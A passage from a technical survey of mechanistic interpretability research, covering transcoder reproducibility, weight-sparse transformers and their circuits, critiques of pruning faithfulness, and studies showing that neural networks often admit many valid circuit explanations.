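Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce every layer's output, were more repeatable than the subcomponents. The average similarity between a latent and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. When they were trained to preserve the final predictions instead, it fell to 0.44 and 0.35, slightly below the subcomponents' scores. Many sets of parts can apparently preserve the predictions about equally well, and having to reproduce every layer's output seems to narrow the choice. Bushnaq and colleagues would rather have a faithful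 decomposition than a repeatable one.

The study of neurons suggests what the repeatable latents might be. Its researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as shared if a latent in the other run both read and wrote in nearly the same directions (a cosine similarity above 0.7). They also checked which latents matched a single neuron in the model:

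| Latents in the dictionary | Shared between runs | Shared and matching a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

A dictionary about 30 times as large had only a little over twice as many shared latents, meaning latents that reappear from run to run. The largest number of shared latents is close to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 if you count positive and negative activations separately. Much of the shared set copies neurons that anyone could have read from the model's weights.

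*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports two more signs that the latents that copy neurons are the most faithful part of the transcoder. It compares how small changes in an MLP's input affect the MLP's output and the transcoder's output, and finds a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two sets of effects. The latents that matched neurons gave the same figure on their own, while the other latents gave about 0.05. In one of two training setups, these other latents also tended to stay fairly close to their random starting directions.

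These tests cover only small changes in the input, not the effects of removing parts. The researchers also did not investigate the latents that recurred without matching a neuron, which made up more than half of the shared latents in the largest dictionary. Some of these may be real features that the model stores across several neurons.

### Picking out the intruder

A part is easier to understand if the texts that activate it have something in common. Bushnaq and colleagues tested for this with *intruder detection*. They gave a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent or latent, plus one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

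The subcomponents scored poorly at first. When the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, the scores rose sharply, to about the level of transcoders trained in the usual way. Transcoders trained on the final predictions scored lower. The cut-off is defensible because removing the subcomponents below it raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. But it limits the test to each subcomponent's clearer uses, and the researchers applied no such cut-off to the transcoders' latents.

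A neuron can seem to have a single meaning if you read only the texts that activate it most. In the study of neurons, those texts were about as coherent as the ones for a transcoder latent, but neurons did noticeably worse when the texts were drawn from the whole range of activations.

When a subcomponent is active on a coherent set of texts, the coherence may be partly due to the causal importance function, the separate network that determines when each subcomponent counts as active.

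Transcoders find some concepts that individual neurons don't represent. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best latent contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time. For neurons, the figure was close to 0%, even though they had scored 0.988 out of 1 on a standard detection test. A part can therefore help to detect a concept without representing it. It is still uncertain whether the model itself uses units for such phrases or whether these units are just convenient for the transcoder.

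### Making every emoticon look surprised

If a description identifies the right parts, changing one of them should have a predictable result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after the opening colon. The difficulty is doing this without affecting colons in ordinary text.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer that responded to the first character of an emoticon and very little else. They edited one of these without any training, by keeping the direction it reads and replacing the direction it writes with one that promotes "o".

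For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a weight matrix, to make the same change with as few side effects as possible. They measured side effects by the KL divergence from the original model, first on the 20 tokens either side of the emoticon and then on text elsewhere:

| Method | Near the emoticon | On other text |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters trained on 10 examples | Better than the manual edit | Worse than the manual edit |
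| Adapters trained on 947 examples | Better than the manual edit | Better than the manual edit |

A person made the edit by hand and it worked, which is encouraging. But the adapters did better after training on only 947 examples of 41 tokens each, fewer than 40,000 tokens in total. The decomposition also helped the adapters somewhat, because the researchers took the training examples from places where the chosen subcomponent was important.

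Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents. They think such edits may be useful when labelled examples are scarce or when people need to understand the change. They did not try the same edit with a transcoder latent, so the experiment does not show whether weights or features are better for editing.

### Description length as a common measure

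Counting active parts treats them all as equally long to describe. A more general approach is to ask how many bits a description takes.

Given a numbered list of the 9,972 subcomponents in use, specifying which 205 the model needs at a particular token takes about 1,440 bits, because there are about 2^1,440 possible sets of 205. Bushnaq and colleagues use a simpler formula that gives each active subcomponent its own index of log₂(9,972), or about 13.3 bits, for a total of about 2,720 bits. The total is higher because the formula also encodes the order of the subcomponents, which is unnecessary.

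Without the shared list, the sender also has to describe the parts, which takes another 5 to 13 million bits at 16 bits per number. The bits needed to name them are negligible by comparison.

For a transcoder with 32,000 latents in each of the four layers and 32 active in each, naming the active ones takes about 1,450 bits, almost the same as for the subcomponents. But the transcoder's message covers only the MLPs, and it also has to include the strengths of the 128 active latents, from which the receiver can calculate each MLP's output by simple addition. The message about subcomponents covers attention as well and doesn't need to include strengths, but the receiver has to run the reduced network on the text to get them.

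Bits are also useful for deciding which subcomponents belong together. Each time the model needs a group of subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues charge

log₂(k) + α × (number of subcomponents in the group)

Here k is the number of groups. The first term is the length of the description needed to name the group to someone who already has the list, and the second is the length needed to describe its contents to someone who doesn't. The researchers have to choose α, which sets how much the second term counts.

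Merging two subcomponents saves bits when the model usually needs both, but wastes them when it needs only one. Suppose the list has about 10,000 entries and the model needs two subcomponents equally often. If half the tokens that need one also need the other, merging saves bits only when α is below about 6.6. If 90% do, merging saves bits for any α up to about 60. The number of groups therefore depends on α, which the researchers say they did not tune carefully. They rarely used the groups, because individual subcomponents were usually clear enough. The method also groups subcomponents only if the model needs them at the same token, so it can't group parts that work together at different tokens in a sentence.

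Description length also explains why the method penalises parts that the model needs often. Every written weight has some rounding error, which does harm each time the model needs that part, so parts needed more often require more precise numbers. If the harm grows with the square of the error, a part needed 1,024 times as often requires five more bits in each of its numbers to keep the total harm the same. The adversarial tests give some reason to doubt this argument's assumption that errors in unneeded parts do no harm.

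All these calculations measure the weights that the model uses. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this is "merely a proxy measure" for what they want, a short description of the computation.

The number of parameters in a set of subcomponents can be a poor measure of how complicated their computation is. A matrix that doubles each of 768 numbers can't be written as a sum of fewer than 768 rank-one parts, which together contain over a million parameters, yet "double everything" describes it completely. Two subcomponents with only 7,680 parameters between them can compute something much more complicated. The first can send a single number to 3,072 neurons that switch on at different thresholds, and the second can combine their outputs into one result. A graph of that result against the input could bend in 3,072 places.

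## A language model trained with few connections

The weight decomposition and the feature dictionaries are both ways to look for simpler parts in a model that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models so that most of the weights are exactly zero. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so a person can follow them one at a time. The three levels of description are then close together, because a feature can be a single neuron and a circuit can be a short list of neurons and individual weights.

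### Keeping most weights at zero

The models are small transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all the weights and gradually reduce the number they keep, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left.

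An ordinary model can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons without penalty. This model has a fixed number of connections to use, so training discourages spreading a concept over more neurons than necessary. The researchers also allow only a quarter of the activations at each node location to be nonzero.

The model keeps one dense part, a table of how often each token follows another. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to interpret, and the sparse weights don't have to store these frequencies.

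### Finding the parts a task needs

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable was defined earlier as a set, or with "+=" if it was defined as a string.

This model's circuits are much finer than the one in GPT-2, where each node was a whole attention head. Here a node is one neuron, one channel (a single number) inside an attention head, or one channel of the residual stream that a block reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero weight.

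To find the circuit for a task, the researchers give every node a switch. Switching a node off replaces its value with its average over the training text (mean ablation). An optimiser then adjusts all the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. The researchers look for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 86% for the right answer.

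The pruned models often give badly calibrated probabilities, so the researchers also rescale and shift the final logits. They say it is unclear whether this is principled. The adjustment makes the circuit's loss a weaker test of whether the circuit reproduces the model's own output.

### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges, and solves the task almost perfectly. It works as follows:

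1. The string opens with one of two tokens, a bracket followed by either a double or a single quotation mark. The first MLP reads this token's embedding.
2. One neuron in that MLP is positive for both tokens, so it detects an opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one.
3. The two neurons write their values to separate channels of the residual stream, which carry them to an attention head in a later layer.
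4. The head uses the first value as its key. Its query at the end of the string is practically constant, so the head attends to wherever the key is large, which is the opening mark.
5. The head copies the second value from there to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

Gao and colleagues checked that the query is close to constant. Fixing it at one value on all training text raised the loss less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero did.

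The explanation covers everything the circuit does on this task, but the circuit's parts also do other things. The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and the head's key and value channels to the rest of the network. Some of the nodes also keep the same meaning on ordinary code. One is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. But the researchers picked that example because it was so clean, and other nodes respond to several things.

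A second circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so this explanation predicts that in a long nested list the model will close only one list when it should close two. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list could also make the model close two lists instead of one.

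These predictions are better evidence than a low loss, because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit. But this circuit is less tidy than the first. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

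### Circuit size and the cost of sparsity

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Gao and colleagues measured size by the number of edges, which favors the sparse model. If two models each need 20 nodes for a task, the one with fewer weights will usually have fewer edges between those nodes.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories, but counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So the advantage doesn't come only from counting edges.

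Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit, at least in image models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, then trained it further to recover its accuracy. The pruned models' circuits had about three or nine times fewer weights than the original's, but slightly more nodes. Circuits in the original model contained 15.0% of all nodes on average, and those in the main pruned models contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

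If the total number of weights stays the same, allowing fewer nonzero ones gives smaller circuits but makes a language model worse at predicting text. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because there are more places for connections. Training for longer improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem.

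Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on everything else, and scattered weights don't form dense blocks. The researchers expect these sparse models never to be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't propose building the most capable models this way.

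### What average ablation leaves untested

When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside each circuit at average values, the model could still do the task, so the circuit is sufficient. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit is also necessary. The second result makes it unlikely that the circuit has a complete backup, like the one for GPT-2's Name Movers.

Neither test establishes that the circuit works the same way inside the full model. An average is one particular value, and in normal use the frozen nodes take many others. The researchers compare their tests with causal scrubbing, a stricter method with two requirements:

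- If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping them should not affect performance.
- If an explanation calls a node irrelevant, replacing its value with any value it takes on training text should not affect performance.

Their circuits don't fully meet either requirement. They tried a version of the first, restricting every node to two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. In early experiments, the second was much harder to satisfy than average ablation. They argue that averages are still a reasonable choice, because moving a model into an unnatural state should usually make it perform worse, and so make the circuit look bigger, not smaller.

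They also prefer to swap in averages rather than activations from a paired prompt. In the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them would leave the name intact, so a search could omit the part of the circuit that copies it.

Another weakness is that the pruning looks for nodes that give the right answer, whereas an explanation of the model should also reproduce its wrong answers. Zhang therefore trained circuits to match the model's own decisions.

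### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori found that the pruning method can produce a small, readable circuit that the original model doesn't use. In one experiment, he used it to find a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's name. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while predicting "he" or "she" about as accurately took around ten. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but the method should not have found a circuit that small for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

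Pruning also changed how some parts of the model behaved, so labels based on the pruned model would be wrong for those parts of the original. One attention head attended to the name in the original model but equally to every token in the pruned one. It still worked after pruning because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive on all tokens except names. Another node responded to male names before pruning and to female names afterwards.

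The most damaging test used prompts such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The two rules give different answers when both names are male or both are female. On those prompts, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits from the 77 successful pruning runs gave it almost none, so they had the wrong rule.

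Normalisation can make a circuit's performance misleading. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the model's last normalisation step then scales up what remains, so a few weak contributions can produce a confident answer. When Drori fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scale made them generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so it isn't a full solution.

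These experiments do not show that the quotation-mark circuit is wrong. Drori replaced removed activations with zero because this gave smaller circuits, but he later thought that replacing them with their averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had about 100 nodes. He criticizes only the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. A commenter on his post, who had worked on parameter decomposition, suggested removing nodes in random or adversarially chosen combinations, as Bushnaq and colleagues do.

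### Single weights on ordinary text

A circuit covers one task, and pruning can distort it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid both problems by studying one weight at a time on text like the model's training data. They set a weight to zero, collect the places where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule for where the weight matters. One such rule is that a weight matters at the words "import" and "from".

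They test a rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies. This has to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else may undo at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all tokens. They repeated the test on ten samples of new text and counted only the weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
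| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. More weights may be understandable than this figure suggests, because the rules can use only nearby tokens and not, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim present their results as evidence that individual weights are identifiable units, not as a complete account of what each one does.

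They looked closely at one neuron that responds to numbers. Labeling it "detects digits" would leave out the different rules its nine incoming weights have, including separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

### Bridges to a dense model

These results come from models that nobody would use for practical work. To study an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected them with "bridges". Before every attention block and every MLP, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back.

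Training penalises inaccurate translations. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other. Ideally the hybrids would include every mixture of sparse and dense layers, but the number of mixtures doubles with each added layer, so the researchers use only hybrids that switch models once.

They then tested whether a part they understood in the sparse model could control the dense one. In a pair of four-layer models, they changed a channel that records the type of quotation mark from double to single. When they applied the corresponding change to the dense model, its probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. Changing a second channel, which records whether a line should end in a colon, had a similar but weaker effect.

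The researchers describe this result as preliminary, and they chose the two channels by hand. The experiment suggests that the dense model stores the type of quotation mark in a form that researchers can find and change through the bridge. It doesn't test whether the dense model detects the mark with two neurons and copies it with one head, as the sparse circuit does. Like a transcoder, the sparse model may reach matching values by a different computation.

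In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to get sparse connections without training a second model from scratch. They approximated each attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small by the product of two sparse ones. After further training, the result had a loss of 3.44, almost the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method needed about 21 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from scratch.

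That further training rewarded predicting the next token, not matching GPT-2, so the new model may have drifted from the one it is supposed to explain. The comparison also casts some doubt on how widely the necessity result holds. On two of four tasks, including indirect object identification, removing the circuits found in the sparse model did almost no harm or even improved the score. But Yan and colleagues trained that model without limiting its activations, so they didn't follow the original method exactly.

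Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to continue this work. One is to build sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in dense models. The other is to train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow and important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. The second would take less compute because the sparse model would not have to cover everything the dense model does. They also say that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparse training would produce circuits too large for anyone to read.

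## Counting every valid explanation of a very small network

Drori's pruned circuits followed two different rules for choosing a pronoun, and both rules worked on the prompts he had used for pruning. Dictionaries of different sizes also yield different features, and repeated weight decompositions yield different subcomponents. Nobody knew in any of these cases how many other descriptions would have passed the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could count every description that passed.

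Méloux and colleagues ask about identifiability, a concept from statistics. A behaviour has an identifiable explanation if exactly one explanation meets the chosen criteria. They call two explanations incompatible if both explain the same behaviour by the same criteria but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Two ways to search

The networks compute logic gates. The main example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To explain a network, researchers have to identify which simpler gates it combines to get XOR and which neurons hold the intermediate results. They can look for either the gates or the neurons first.

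In the circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues first run parts of the network one at a time, with all other neurons and connections removed. A part that gets every test input right is a perfect circuit. They then try to interpret each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate, by choosing a boundary and treating activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. This interpretation must be a consistent mapping, which means that translating a neuron's inputs into 0s and 1s and then applying the gate gives the same answer as running the neuron and then translating its activation.

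The algorithm-first search begins with a formula for XOR, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both". The researchers then look for neurons that hold "at least one" and "not both", and test each candidate with interchange interventions:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations.
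3. Make the same swap in the formula.
4. Check whether the network and the formula now give the same output.

Suppose the base is (0, 0), the source is (1, 0), and the neuron is supposed to hold "at least one". In the formula, the swap changes "at least one" from 0 to 1. "Not both" stays at 1, so the formula's output changes from 0 to 1, and the network's output must also change from 0 to 1 to match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all pairs of base and source for which the outputs match. Two binary inputs give 16 pairs, so a single mismatch lowers the accuracy to about 94%. Méloux and colleagues required 100% for every intermediate result.

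### Tens of thousands of explanations for XOR

The main XOR network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with no errors, which had 535.8 consistent interpretations each on average and 45,543 in total. In the algorithm-first search, the researchers tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect placements, with some for each formula. They consider most of these explanations incompatible with one another.

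The details they give for another XOR network of the same size help to explain why the numbers are so large. One of its circuits has 24 interpretations. Call two of the neurons in its first hidden layer N1 and N2. N1's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1 and highest when both are 0, which leaves two gaps where a boundary could go:

| Inputs | N1 with the boundary at −0.003 | N1 with the boundary at 0.321 |
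|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Meaning | "not both" | "neither" |

In half of the 24 interpretations, N1 means "not both" and N2 means "neither". In the other half, the meanings are swapped.

An interchange intervention can tell these readings apart by running the network on the base input (1, 1) but giving N1 the activation it has on (0, 1). If N1 means "neither", its value is 0 on both inputs, so the output should stay at 0. If N1 means "not both", its value changes from 0 to 1, and so should the output. Checking the readings on ordinary inputs doesn't test this, because no ordinary input gives N1 its activation for (0, 1) while giving N2 its activation for (1, 1).

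The algorithm-first search does make such tests. In every perfect placement on this network, N2 holds "both" or its opposite, and N1, where it is used, holds "neither" or its opposite. So the 12 interpretations that assign "not both" to N1 are wrong for the full network. Much of the circuit-first search's huge count seems to come from a weak test.

Other interpretations differ only in cases that can't arise. In some, a neuron in the second layer computes "N1 or N2", while in others it copies N1. When N1 means "not both" and N2 means "neither", these readings disagree only if N1 is 0 and N2 is 1, which would require both inputs to be 1 and both to be 0 at the same time.

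Interventions still left more than one valid explanation. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect placements in this network, for a total of 12 placements. One reason is that "at least one" could be in N1 or in a third neuron, N3, and swapping either neuron alone changed the output as the formula predicts.

### Wider networks, more tasks and real images

Méloux and colleagues repeated the count on many networks of different widths. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. These figures exclude networks for which a search found no explanations. The circuit-first counts are too low because the researchers tested only circuits that omitted more than 30%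 of the network.

Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that size should decide between explanations, since having one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different one.

When networks with three neurons per hidden layer were trained on several gates at once, the number of explanations per network fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many things with the same weights. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit had more interpretations, so the average total number of explanations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Some networks that computed a gate without any training also had several explanations.

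They also tried a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. It has two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and a single output. They could list circuits only from the first three-neuron layer onwards, where they found 3,209. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, it can be joined to any of these, so the whole network would have at least 3,209. This shows that a network trained on real images can also have multiple circuits, but the part they counted is as small as the XOR network.

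### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its heads and MLPs, so nobody can list all of its circuits, but researchers can still look for two that both work. Chen, Jin and colleagues did this for the indirect-object task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections.

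One circuit had 1,158 connections and another had 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. With everything else set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name higher on every test sentence. With either circuit removed, the model was right about 46% of the time, no better than guessing between two names. Another circuit had just three connections, and for each of the three there were other good circuits that did not use it.

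Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that, even in normal operation, the model contains many distinct mechanisms that share few connections and can each support the task alone. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that many circuits pass the test. A model with 96% of its connections set to zero is very different from one in normal operation, and the circuit only has to rank one name above another. Drori's search found a small circuit for a nonsense task, so a search that can choose freely among 32,000 connections may well build circuits the model doesn't use.

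### Circuits for rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and it should continue with the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, an automatic search that removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the output. They ran it three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

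The circuits varied a lot. In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared 38.5% of their connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Most of the variation therefore came from rerunning the search on new samples, and very little came from word frequency.

The differences also mattered little for performance:

- Connections that the search selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands too, by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
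- The connections selected in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models.
- In those models, the researchers swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band worked equally well.

The last result is limited evidence of how the model finds the answer. The swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the model has probably already found the answer. Swapping activations there would transfer the answer regardless of how the model had found it.

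Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers in which one cue token meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from a memorised table". Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two jobs. In those six, the connections specific to one job didn't help with the other. The researchers found a similar split between structure and function in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement. They didn't test whether the circuits differ at particular word positions, or in the features inside a head or MLP.

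### Changing how the search is done

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, keeping the model and task fixed while varying seven choices an analyst has to make, including the search method, the ablation, the measure of success and the cut-off for circuit size. Every option came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cut-off.

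Mahale is concerned with regulation because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale therefore used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers contribute most and how many parts the circuit has. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement, given for 41.1% of circuits, attributed the behaviour to many parts, with early layers contributing most. The next, given for 28.5%, attributed it to a few parts in late layers. When Mahale compared only the layers, and only for circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still differed.

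The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. They also tended to be right on different sentences. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two circuits both succeeded or both failed on about 60.3% of sentences. Given how often each succeeded, chance alone would produce about 59.7% agreement, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale takes this as an answer to Makou and colleagues, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences.

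### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which circuits the studies include. Makou and colleagues used one search method with one setting per model, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale let the method vary and kept many circuits that can't do the task. A third of them have only ten connections. Accuracy rose from 51% in the smallest circuits, about the same as a coin toss, to 95% in the largest. Two circuits that can't do the task may differ, but that doesn't mean there are two valid explanations.

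The studies also summarise agreement differently. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. This is about what chance would produce, because the circuits were right on about 88% to 96% of examples, depending on the model. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time and make unrelated errors agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of examples. If each is right 96% of the time, they agree on 92%. Mahale's study found similar raw agreement, which reached 92% for the most accurate circuits, while kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size.

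Low kappa suggests that the circuits are incomplete, because two complete circuits would both reproduce the model's errors and so would agree with each other. It does not show that the circuits use different mechanisms. If two circuits contained the same mechanism but each lacked a different small piece of it, they would fail on different sentences and succeed in the same way on the rest.

The main evidence that the circuits share a mechanism is their shared connections and how well the remaining connections transfer between bands. This evidence is fairly good for copying with one search method, but it doesn't extend to all the methods that Mahale compared.

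A single faithful circuit may contain more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit that combined the mechanisms for two tasks and was about as faithful as circuits found for each task separately. Counting circuits is therefore an unreliable way to count mechanisms, because the result can be too high or too low.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

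Researchers can count exhaustively in a language model if they first narrow the candidates. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons at a time and tested all 4,096 subsets on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of the 12 neurons with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

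This made the model favour the intermediate step, such as Simba, in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect. The full group was rarely necessary, since the smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. Among the questions where the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

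Two separate subsets need not be two mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 0.5. If the preference is 2.2, any five neurons reverse it, so there are many pairs of separate groups. If the preference is 4.2, a group needs nine neurons, so any two groups overlap. The mechanism is the same in both cases: the 12 neurons' contributions add up. Yavuz's measurements roughly fit this explanation. A sum of the neurons' separate effects, scaled down somewhat, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's preference was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, and the study is small.

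The same groups worked on rephrased questions but had little effect on questions about other subjects. An earlier experiment shows why random neurons shouldn't be the only control. In a smaller Qwen3 model, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that they held information about the particular country.

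### Complete but not unique

A network can have more than one complete explanation. In the XOR network with published details, one formula is "at least one, and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)". They can use the same two neurons, and exchanging the meanings of 0 and 1 in those neurons turns one formula into the other. Both predict the same output for every input and every swap, so if one is complete, the other is too, and it is doubtful that they should count as two explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

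Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, separate such translations from real rivals by defining two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence, they make many variants of each model that should preserve its algorithm, then check whether the variants' activations can be told apart. They tested this on transformers that detect whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. All the models were at least 96% accurate, but some sorted the list and others counted duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average equivalence score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

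Explanations that predict different results for the same intervention can't all be complete, because at most one prediction is right. The two readings of N1 conflict in this way. So do the two placements of "at least one", if each is taken to mean that no other neuron matters. Someone who places it only in N3 would predict that changing N1 alone doesn't affect the output, but it does. Each placement leaves out a neuron that matters, so an account that included both would be better. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard along these lines, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify every omission by its causal effect.

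The same reasoning applies to circuits in language models. Two circuits with different connections give different predictions about which connections the model can't lose without damage, so they aren't equivalent descriptions. Even if Makou and colleagues are right that their circuits share one mechanism, no single circuit describes it completely. They recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. This removes much of the noise, but may also remove alternative routes the model could use.

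### Prediction and control

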